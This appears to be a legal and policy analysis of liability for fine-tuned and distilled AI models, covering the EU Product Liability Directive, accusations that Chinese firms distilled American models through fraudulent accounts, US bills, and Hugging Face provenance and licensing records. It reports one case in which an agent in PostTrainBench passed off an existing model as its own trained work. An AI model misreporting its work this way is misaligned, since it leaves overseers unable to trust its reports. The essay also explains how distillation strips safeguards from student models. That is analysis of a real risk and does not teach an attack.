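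The Directive's definition of control creates another risk for the publisher, even if the original weights were sound. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the manufacturer then can't avoid liability by showing that the modification introduced the defect later. An open licence expressly authorises everyone to modify the model, so a literal reading of the Directive could make the publisher liable for defects that strangers introduce.

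Legislators probably did not intend this. Their example of consent is a maker of smart home appliances that agrees to let another company supply updates, and they wrote that failing to prohibit a component does not amount to consent. But a licence that permits fine-tuning goes further than failing to prohibit it. Until a court rules on this, a commercial publisher can't be sure that the risk of fine-tuning has passed to whoever does it. A disclaimer in the licence won't protect the publisher from the patient's claim, because the Directive does not allow contracts to limit an injured person's rights.

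The answer could also change if the publisher had released the weights in summer 2026, because the old rules would then probably apply to the publisher and the new ones to the company. The patient might argue that each download is a newly supplied product, like each refrigerator from a production line, but the Directive doesn't settle whether this is true of files.

### Finding and paying

The patient may not know whose weights the company used. She has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company liable for it. The three years for suing the base model's publisher therefore don't start while the publisher's identity is hidden from her. She must also sue within ten years of the product's first supply, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this longer limit for the modified product,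 but minor updates do not.

If the publisher is outside the EU, she can sue its EU importer or authorised representative. If no liable company in the EU can be found, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within one month of her request becomes liable itself. The same rule can apply to an online marketplace that gives consumers the impression that it supplies the product.

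If a court finds both the company and the publisher liable, their liability is joint and several, so the patient can collect all her damages from either one, even if the other is bankrupt. Whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law.

Neither defendant can reduce its liability by showing that a malicious user had planted false advice on the forum. Either can ask for a reduction if the patient was careless, for example by ignoring a clear warning from her doctor.

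The one concession to small software makers is that a company using their software as a component can agree in a contract not to seek reimbursement from them. A start-up with ten employees that sells a fine-tuned model to a large insurer could insist on such a clause, but the patient could still sue the start-up directly.

### A training run that nobody logged

The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the conversation and her hospital records, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. This could include:

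- the company's instructions to the agent, and the agent's log
- the 2,000 forum conversations
- the original and fine-tuned weights
- the results of any safety tests, and the name of whoever approved the release.

The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can restrict who sees trade secrets. It can also require the company to compile its records into a form that the patient can understand. But the Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by anyone who isn't a party to the case. If the agent's supplier has the log and the company can't access it, the patient has to rely on German procedural law or sue the supplier as well.

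If the company refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise. The presumption probably doesn't apply if nobody logged the agent's run, because the company only has to disclose evidence at its disposal. Taken alone, this limit would treat a company that keeps no records better than one that keeps records and withholds them.

Other rules limit that advantage. A court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble's example is a product that lacks legally required logging equipment. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events, but this duty applies to medical devices only from August 2028, and it covers how a system operates, not how an agent trained it.

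The EU's Medical Device Regulation is more useful to the patient because it already applies. An app that advises individual patients about their medicines is probably a medical device. Its manufacturer has to manage risks and to verify and validate the software during development. A company with no record of how its model was trained or tested would have trouble rebutting evidence that it had skipped these steps, although the lack of a record would not in itself prove a breach.

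A court also presumes the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. Because she still has to establish a likelihood, Hacker and Holweg overstate the rule when they call it a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof. The European Parliament and Council wrote that they wanted to avoid a reversal.

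In this case she might not need the presumption. Her expert could ask the app the same question 100 times and count how often it recommends the dangerous combination. Once she proves the defect, the court can presume causation because lithium poisoning is a typical result of that advice. The log would show why the agent produced an unsafe model, but she doesn't have to prove that.

The company needs the log more than she does, because it has to prove its own defences. It might argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the company itself knew, and a single question about lithium would have revealed this defect.

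The defence might be more likely to succeed for a trait passed on through training data that looked harmless. Even then, the company would have to show that nobody could have discovered the behaviour it caused, which is harder than showing that the data looked normal. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

The company would also want the log when seeking a contribution from the publisher. Hacker and Holweg recommend audit trails for such disputes and propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models. New legislation would allow a court to presume the original developer responsible if the developer had not deposited a reference copy. They say the repository would not be compulsory in practice, because developers could rebut the presumption with other evidence. Developers would still face considerable pressure to use it. The repository would help most with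 closed models, since anyone can save a copy of published weights.

### Whether a new provider is always a new manufacturer

Hacker and Holweg argue for a one-to-one match between a "new provider" under the AI Act and a "new manufacturer" under the Directive. Their argument has four steps:

1. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer.
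2. The Directive takes the meaning of "substantial" from EU or national product safety law, if that law contains a threshold.
3. For AI, the AI Act is more specific than general product safety law and therefore takes precedence.
4. A change that makes someone a new provider under the AI Act therefore also makes them a new manufacturer.

The medicines app shows that a company's position can differ greatly under the two laws, though companies would find it convenient to assess a modification once for both. Training on 2,000 conversations falls far below the European Commission's one-third threshold, so the company is not the provider of a new general-purpose model, but it is still the manufacturer of the app that injured the patient.

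Hacker and Holweg could answer that the one-third threshold is the problem. Under their test, which adds a review of likely consequences, a small amount of training on risky data can count as substantial. The company would then be both a provider and a manufacturer. But the Commission has not adopted that test, so the match reflects their proposal more than current law.

Treating the company as the provider of a general-purpose model would also impose duties that don't address the mistake. The company would have to write a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, neither of which would have revealed the bad advice about lithium.

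The third step of the argument is doubtful too. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification concerns AI systems and their conformity assessments. For general-purpose models, only the Commission's guidelines set a threshold. Where product safety law has no threshold, the Directive applies its own test. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

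Compute is irrelevant to this test. Turning a general assistant into a medicines adviser that recommends a poisonous combination would probably meet it. But if the publisher's original risk assessment had foreseen medical fine-tuning, the change might not count as substantial, however dangerous it was. The company in Leipzig would still be liable, because it developed the app and sells it under its own name.

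Hacker and Holweg accept elsewhere that a modifier may be a manufacturer under the Directive whether or not it is a provider under the AI Act. That is the better view, and internal use is another case where the two roles can differ. Suppose a factory fine-tunes a model to guide its own maintenance staff, and an employee is injured after following the model's instructions. The factory may have no provider duties because it never put the model on the market. But the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, so the employee may still have a claim.

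The match is much closer for AI systems than for models. The Leipzig company is the provider of an AI system, the app, and the preamble says such providers should count as manufacturers. If the company sold only the fine-tuned weights to other app makers, it would have no system of its own and would remain far below the one-third threshold. It could then be strictly liable for a defective component without having any provider duties under the AI Act.

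## The dispute over Chinese distillation of American models

The publisher of an open-weight model chooses to let others build on it, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, and their terms restrict customers from using the models' answers to train competing ones. Since February 2026, American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of using answers in this way on a very large scale.

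### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on programming and tool use. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in its own training. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month.

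Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate, since leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. It objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude.

The US government took up the complaint on 23 April in a memorandum to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office. He accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models and promised to share intelligence with affected companies (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). In June Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026)). In July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling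 Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026)).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's first report. The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. Moonshot alone had allegedly used 18 models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies described the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying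 that the government directed them.

A Reuters investigation in November, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples, on which they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Such papers show that Chinese developers distil American models openly and often, but they are not evidence that anyone used a false account.

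### China's replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. On 27 July China's commerce ministry in turn accused many American AI companies of distilling Chinese models during research, development and training (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

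The ministry answered the September advisory the next day. It called distillation a common, neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and described the allegations as groundless and without legal basis. It also promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-owned *Global Times*, add that the advisory provided no evidence.

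The ministry is right that distillation is ordinary practice, as the American agencies concede, but this does not rebut the charge that companies obtained access under false identities. The July claim is too general to check. Even if it is true, the American companies may have done nothing wrong, because many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that permit distillation.

The complaint about evidence is stronger. The advisory lists the models each company allegedly used, but outsiders can't verify the list without account records held by Anthropic, OpenAI and other competitors of the accused companies.

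Chinese officials took a softer line in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to an American official quoted by AsiaOne. They made no concrete commitments.

American companies also disagree with one another. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. Caixin Global reports that the signatories urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate development with unauthorised data acquisition, and to deal with unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial measures. Several of them sell chips or publish open-weight models, so they would lose business if Congress restricted distillation broadly.

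### Which legal wrong fits

Breach of contract is the legal claim that best fits distillation. Someone who opens an account, accepts terms that forbid training a rival model, and then trains one has breached those terms. As with Gemma's terms, the claim is weaker against a company that got the model's answers from someone else. An operator could also break the terms unintentionally if its training agent used a commercial model to write training examples.

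A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. That can't be the whole explanation, since a contract claim depends on what the terms of service prohibit. Anthropic would probably have more trouble proving how much money it lost to a better-trained competitor, and then collecting damages in China.

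If the accounts were false, a charge of fraud in obtaining access fits well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. *Just Security* considers the Act potentially a more direct fit than trade-secret law, but doubts that prosecutors could enforce indictments against people in China. However, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person who is entitled to obtain information does not violate the Act by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A company that opened an account honestly and broke only the provider's rule on training would therefore have a strong defence.

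Trade-secret law is less certain. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's weights qualify, but distillation uses the answers that the developer sells to the public, not the weights. American law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully.

The developer could reply that using false accounts is an unlawful way to obtain information, and that millions of answers together can reveal what no single answer does. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives this reply some support, because a federal appeals court held that copying a huge number of insurance quotes from a website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up each quote. It is an open question whether the same reasoning applies to a model's answers.

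Copyright is the legal claim that fits distillation worst, because the student model contains none of the teacher's weights and the teacher's answers probably have no copyright protection without a human author. OpenAI's terms also assign to the customer any rights OpenAI has in an answer. A laboratory that sued over training on its model's answers would have to argue that training on protected text is infringement, which American developers deny when authors and newspapers sue them.

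### The two bills

Congress is considering penalties that do not depend on any of these claims. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

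- get around access controls, identity checks or geographical restrictions
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- violate terms that specifically prohibit using the model to train another.

Officials may infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, or from how they coincide with another model's development. Training that complies with the owner's terms is not an attack.

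Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to determine which foreign entities had carried out attacks and publicly list those that had done so in the past year. A committee would then vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the companies on it. The president could also choose to freeze their property in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing with them.

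Oddly, the vote must take place within 210 days but concerns only attacks after the first assessment is complete. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, the committee will have only 30 days of new conduct to consider. The campaigns that prompted the bill could lead to frozen property but not, by themselves, to this vote.

The Senate's BLADE Act has similar aims. Senators Bill Hagerty, Tim Scott, Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced it on 5 August. According to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty (*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026), the bill would direct the government to identify and expose foreign attackers and help companies detect them. It would also authorise export controls and financial sanctions. The office says attacks typically combine evasion of technical controls, false credentials and breach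 of terms, whereas any one of these is enough under the House bill.

Neither bill appears to have become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS. In June the sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions of the defence bill on 6 October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On 15 November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass Huizenga's bill (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

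The main criticism of the bill is that it relies on terms of service. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that these are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. She would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it lists, because that evidence would probably come from AI companies' disclosures.

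The bill's text supports her concern about research. Suppose a university in Toronto studies how biases spread by training a small model on 3,000 answers from an American model, whose terms forbid training any model on its answers. This meets the third condition. Canada is not a "country of concern", but the bill also covers any foreign person who carries out an attack, wherever that person is. The government might never notice such a small project, and it could decline to impose sanctions. But if it identified the university as an attacker, it would have to put the university on the public list.

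Sanctions could also affect American companies that had nothing to do with distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warns that sanctions would raise hard questions for businesses with products built on Chinese open-weight models. If the president blocked Moonshot's property, for instance, an American company could no longer pay Moonshot for a licence and might have to work out whether it could keep using weights it had already downloaded.

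In October two members of the House proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), the institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers. It would be more sensible to settle that definition before imposing sanctions.

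### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The published figures can't settle this. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens, together they would come to

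16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens,

or about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. But DeepSeek's small reasoning models needed only about 800,000 examples, a twentieth of the number of exchanges that Anthropic reported. Distillation could therefore matter a great deal to a model's reasoning or programming while supplying a tiny share of its data.

Cost comparisons are also inconclusive. The September advisory said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained through malicious distillation. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the official training of its V3 model and excluded earlier research. The advisory fairly warns against treating the figure as the full cost of a leading model, but it does not show how much worse the model would have been without answers from American models.

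To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without those answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies have the data and settings to do so. Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular company. The official may be right, but made the claim with much more confidence than the public evidence supports.

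### Whether American developers can object

American laboratories trained their own models on text from the internet, often without permission and perhaps sometimes in breach of websites' terms. After Anthropic's February report, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes a rival model, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

Just Security answers that the Chinese companies deliberately circumvented restrictions using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, whereas American courts can hold American laboratories responsible for any copyright infringement. It adds that the US government has an interest in keeping advanced capabilities away from China's military, regardless of how the American laboratories behaved.

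The point about fraud is convincing. A writer whose books trained Claude may have a good claim against Anthropic, but this doesn't entitle a third company to open accounts under false names. The national security argument may justify sanctions, but it doesn't settle the question of fairness. The charge of hypocrisy is strongest against the claim that learning from a model's answers is theft in itself. A laboratory that considers it fair to learn from other people's published writing will struggle to explain why learning from its model's answers is different, except by pointing to the contract.

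### Responsibility for an unauthorised student

The dispute has mostly been about what the teacher model's developer lost, but other people may be at risk if the student model has the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can weaken safety training, and warns that criminals or governments could use the resulting models for cyberattacks or weapons development.

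A student model trained on another model's answers can lack that model's safeguards even if no one deliberately removed them. Some safeguards, such as filters that check questions and answers, are outside the original model, so the student can't learn them from its answers. Others are part of how the model behaves, such as its habit of refusing dangerous requests. But a company that asks 100,000 programming questions will receive few refusals, and it has a reason to discard them because they don't teach programming. Hidden traits in the data are unlikely to make up for the missing refusals, since they usually pass only between models with the same base.

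The student model's developer should be held responsible first. It chose the questions, decided what to discard, and could have tested the student and added safeguards before release. If the student is a general-purpose model on the EU market, its developer also has the provider's duties for that model, and the teacher's developer has none of them.

Suppose a laboratory in Shenzhen shortens an American model's answers about household chemicals by removing the warnings, trains its own model on them, and publishes the weights. A Dutch company builds a cleaning app on the laboratory's model. The app tells a man to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, and the fumes damage his lungs. Under the EU's new product liability rules, he can claim against the Dutch company, and perhaps against the laboratory if it released the weights commercially.

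He would have a weak claim against the American developer, because its model gave the warning. Even if its model had given the same bad advice, the developer could say that the student contains none of its weights and that it had forbidden training on its model's answers. Its defense would be weaker if it had sold the answers for training, because it would have been paid for its part in creating the student and could have insisted on safety tests.

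A better argument against the American developer would be that it guarded its model carelessly. California's Supreme Court has faced a similar question about stolen vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), it held that a woman who left her key in the ignition was not liable for an accident that the thief caused. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, it upheld liability for leaving a two-ton truck unlocked overnight, with the key inside, in an area where theft was likely. The truck was also more dangerous than a car in the hands of someone who might not know how to drive it.

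By the same reasoning, a developer should take more care with a model that can carry out cyberattacks than with one that writes advertisements. After the reports of 2026, the developer could hardly claim that distillation was unforeseeable. But it would be responsible for poor control over access, not for everything the student model does. A developer that searched for suspicious accounts and closed them promptly should usually have done enough. The injured person would also have to prove that the student model got the dangerous ability from that developer's model.

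One defence that the three agencies recommend, according to The Next Web, is to subtly alter answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could create a new responsibility for the developer. If it only leaves out detail, the student model may just learn less. But if it deliberately gives wrong answers about medicines or electrical wiring, it introduces a flaw that could injure people who have no part in the dispute, and it could not then blame the student's maker alone. If the developer's suspicion is mistaken, an honest customer would receive the wrong answers and have no reason to check them.

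The House bill does not address lost safeguards. A company could face sanctions for distilling an American model even if it tested the student thoroughly and made it safer than its teacher, while a company that independently developed an equally capable model and released it without safeguards would not have committed a "model extraction attack". Sanctions also would not compensate anyone. If the president froze the Shenzhen laboratory's American assets, the man with damaged lungs would need the US government's permission to collect his damages from those assets.

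## What Hugging Face records about derivative models

The evidence behind the distillation accusations is mostly in private account records, but open-weight models leave a public record because developers usually publish them on a hosting site. The largest such site, Hugging Face, had about 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. A model's page there can have a description, known as a model card, and labels for the licence, the training datasets and the base model. Uploaders supply all of this information.

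### Family trees

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the labels of 1.86 million models and used them to draw family trees, which link each derivative to the model its uploader named as the base. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct derivatives, five fine-tuned and thirteen quantized. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own. If a model at the bottom of this tree gave harmful advice, an investigator might have to examine the work of several other developers as well as IBM's.

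Long chains like this account for a small share of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation, based on annotators' checks of the ancestry of 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. The true share may be higher, because the chart that gives this figure also attributes 7%, 5% and 4% of downloads to different kinds of second-round change, which would total 16% if none overlapped. Even 7% would be tens of millions of downloads.

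Licences often change along the way. Among 320,065 links between a parent and a child, Laufer and colleagues found a different licence on the child in about 15%. If that rate applied independently to every link, the chance of at least one change in three generations would be

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 0.39.

Most licence changes went from restrictive or commercial licences, such as Gemma's and Llama's, towards permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued. That is plausible, but they measured only the licence labels and not why developers changed them. A new label also isn't always a breach. Someone who trains a LoRA adapter may put a permissive licence on the adapter, which is their own work, without meaning to change the terms of the base model.

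About two thirds of all models have a model card, and where both a parent and its derivative have one, the parent's is about twice as long on average. Roughly 30% of derivatives have a card with wording that suggests software generated it. A short card can be adequate if it links to the parent's card for everything else, but then the reader depends on that link being present and correct.

### How many models name a parent

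Bin Adil and Aamir say that over 60% of models document no parent, a figure that comes from *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* by Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025). But Horwitz and colleagues say that 60% of models have no documentation at all and, separately, that fewer than 30% name their parent.

Even the claim about documentation seems to omit a qualification found in one of the works they cite for it. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined about 800,000 models and found that 36% had no card. The total reached about 60% only after adding models whose cards had no useful information about their origins. The 36% figure fits much better with Laufer and colleagues' later finding that a third of models have no card.

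*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) has the most precise count of models that declare a base model. In August 2025, 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face declared one, and about 70% did not. Some of the rest have no base model to declare because their developers trained them from scratch. The share of derivatives that don't declare a base model is therefore lower, but nobody can calculate it from the labels alone.

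A card that mentions the model's origins may still omit its immediate parent. The 2024 researchers checked 500 cards by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the informative cards named the actual parent. Many named only the original model. Such a card identifies the first developer but leaves out everyone who modified the model in between, including anyone who may have introduced a flaw.

Records of training data are scarcer still. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of models list any training datasets in the field for them. This understates disclosure, since a developer can also describe the data in the card's text or in a paper. Longpre and colleagues' annotators checked those sources too and found more disclosure among popular models, though it was declining. Models with disclosed and publicly available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

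### Applications that drop a model's licence

The best-known licence audit followed models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub, a site where developers publish code. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, started with 9,112 models that had more than 20 "likes". They searched GitHub for Python files that named these models, then analysed the code's structure to confirm that it ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. They compared each model's licence with the licences in the application's files and counted a breach in 128,568 of 362,424 links between models and applications, or 35.5%.

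A breach here means that the model's licence and the application's licence conflict under a table of compatibility rules. The researchers took most of the table from existing sources but wrote the rules for AI licences themselves. One of those rules requires an application to include the model's original terms. In 84.9% of the breaches, a model with an AI licence, such as Llama's, was used in an application with a permissive licence.

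The breach rate for the same step depends heavily on which compatibility table is used. It is 3.2% with the European Commission's rules and 1.1% with those of an earlier academic study. Jewitt and colleagues say these tables were not designed for AI licences, which is a good reason not to rely on the low figures.

But 35.5% is probably too high as an estimate of actual breaches. Duties to pass on a model's terms usually apply to people who distribute the model or a product that contains it. Many applications contain only the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs the program, so the developer has published no copy of the model, and the application's MIT licence covers only the developer's own code. The audit is better evidence of how often someone who reads only the application's licence would miss a restriction on the model.

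*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by the same group, traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. In the remaining chains, permissive terms were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while each type of restrictive licence was kept less than 7% of the time. For example, the licence of StarCoder, a model for writing code, prohibits certain uses, but of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 declared a different type.

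This audit counts a licence as lost whenever its type appears upstream but not downstream. That is disputable for datasets, because courts have not settled whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. If it doesn't, the model's developer had no obligation to pass on. The researchers also treated the label "other" as no licence, although publishers also use it for custom licences, so the 62.3% figure may be too high.

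### Missing licence texts and notices

The Apache 2.0, BSD and MIT licences require every copy to include the licence text and any copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues' *Permissive-Washing* audit checked the files of 4,077 models with one of these labels. Of these models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a notice naming the rights holder. Among applications in the same chains, 74.2% had both.

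The researchers attribute the difference partly to how the two sites work. Developers on GitHub usually add a LICENSE file, while those on Hugging Face tend to just state the licence in the model card. Large organisations do no better. Among 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the most followed organisations, only seven had both the licence text and a notice.

The audit counts a model as non-compliant if either item is missing, but this doesn't prove that anyone broke a licence. A developer who owns a model can't breach their own licence by leaving out the text. A court might also treat the label "MIT" as permission in itself, since the developer chose it and users reasonably rely on it. The problem arises when someone fine-tunes the model and publishes the result, because they are supposed to keep a notice that may never have existed. A missing notice also makes responsibility harder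 to trace, because the notice may be the only place where the files name an owner.

Even among models that had everything required, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved the model's notice. As with the 2025 audit, some of these applications probably contained no copy of the model, so they had no notice to preserve.

### One model through three generations

Suppose a laboratory in Bergen publishes an open-weight model called Fjord-8B. Its licence prohibits using the model to calculate drug doses, and its card warns that it confuses milligrams with micrograms. Three other people then build on it in turn:

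| Uploader | What they do | Fact lost |
|---|---|---|
| A student in Porto | Fine-tunes Fjord-8B on 20,000 answers about animal health that a commercial AI wrote. Training software generates the card, which names the base but lists the dataset as "unknown" | Another AI wrote the training data |
| A hobbyist in Osaka | Quantizes the student's model, names it as the base, and labels the result Apache 2.0 | The licence prohibits dose calculations |
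| A start-up in Denver | Fine-tunes the Osaka version on clinic records and leaves the base field empty | The model descends from Fjord-8B |

Someone who finds the Osaka version can still discover the prohibition and the warning by following two links back to Bergen. Because the start-up leaves the field empty, its Denver model has no link to follow. A company that makes software for vets downloads the Denver model, and its program recommends a thousand times the right dose for a dog. The company saw a permissive licence, no parent and no warning, although the Bergen laboratory's warning was on a public page. The company also can't test whether the original model makes the same mistake, unless it can work out the parent from the weights.

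By contrast, following the links would never have recovered the fact lost in Porto, because only the student knew which AI had written the answers.

### Declared parents and bills of materials

The simplest remedy would be for Hugging Face to require uploaders to name a parent model or state that there is none. It has already asked volunteers to fill in missing entries. A declaration would prove only what the uploader claimed, though a false one could be useful evidence against them. Horwitz and colleagues think forcing developers to document their models is "doomed to fail", because programmers rarely document their code either. That objection is weaker for the parent's name than for a full description, because a fine-tuning program has to load the base model and can usually record its name automatically.

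A bill of materials goes further by listing a product's components in a format that software can read. The two main standards are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation. Both originally covered ordinary software, but SPDX 3.0 and recent versions of CycloneDX also have fields for models and datasets. If the vets' software company had a complete list for each of its products, it could find every one that contained a descendant of Fjord-8B within minutes of hearing about the flaw.

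But a list can have all the required fields and still omit facts an investigator needs. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an OWASP tool to generate lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every list had all the required fields, but these cover little beyond the format's basic structure and the model's identity. Information about limitations, safety risks and responsible use was often sparse or missing.

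Few developers use these lists so far. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the limited adoption of the AI standards to low awareness, immature tools, the work of keeping lists up to date and competing formats. In a survey it cites, only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials even for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues add that no tool fills in the two formats automatically for a whole chain. The OWASP tool does this for a single model, but it can't supply facts that the model's page leaves out.

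### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature lets people detect tampering with a file. The publisher's software calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single weight, the hash changes and the check fails. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. If a trusted organisation vouches for who holds the key, the signature also shows who published the file.

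A signature does not show how anyone trained the model, because the calculation uses only the finished file and the key. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent submitted Alibaba's official model as its own work, and the agent's operator could have produced a valid signature for that file. The base developer's signature doesn't help with derivatives, since any change to the weights invalidates it. A modifier could sign a statement that includes the hash of the base, but this would prove only that the modifier made the claim and that nobody had altered it since.

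Proving how a model was trained requires a record made during training by a system the modifier can't manipulate. Erfan and colleagues describe several such experimental systems. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials as training runs, with hashes of the datasets and details of the computing environment. AICert uses special hardware to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the resulting model. Anyone relying on such a record has to trust the platform or the chip instead of the modifier.

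Even a trusted record of the training in Porto would not have revealed that a commercial AI wrote the answers, because a dataset's hash identifies the file but not its author. A hash also doesn't reveal whether the data carries a hidden trait from another model.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. There seems to be no published count of signed models on Hugging Face.

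### A register of models and modifications

Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, in addition to their repository of unmodified reference copies. A dated entry would show who had claimed to modify which model before any dispute began, and a reference copy would let a court test that claim. An entry without a copy would prove little more than a label on Hugging Face does, unless the law penalised false entries.

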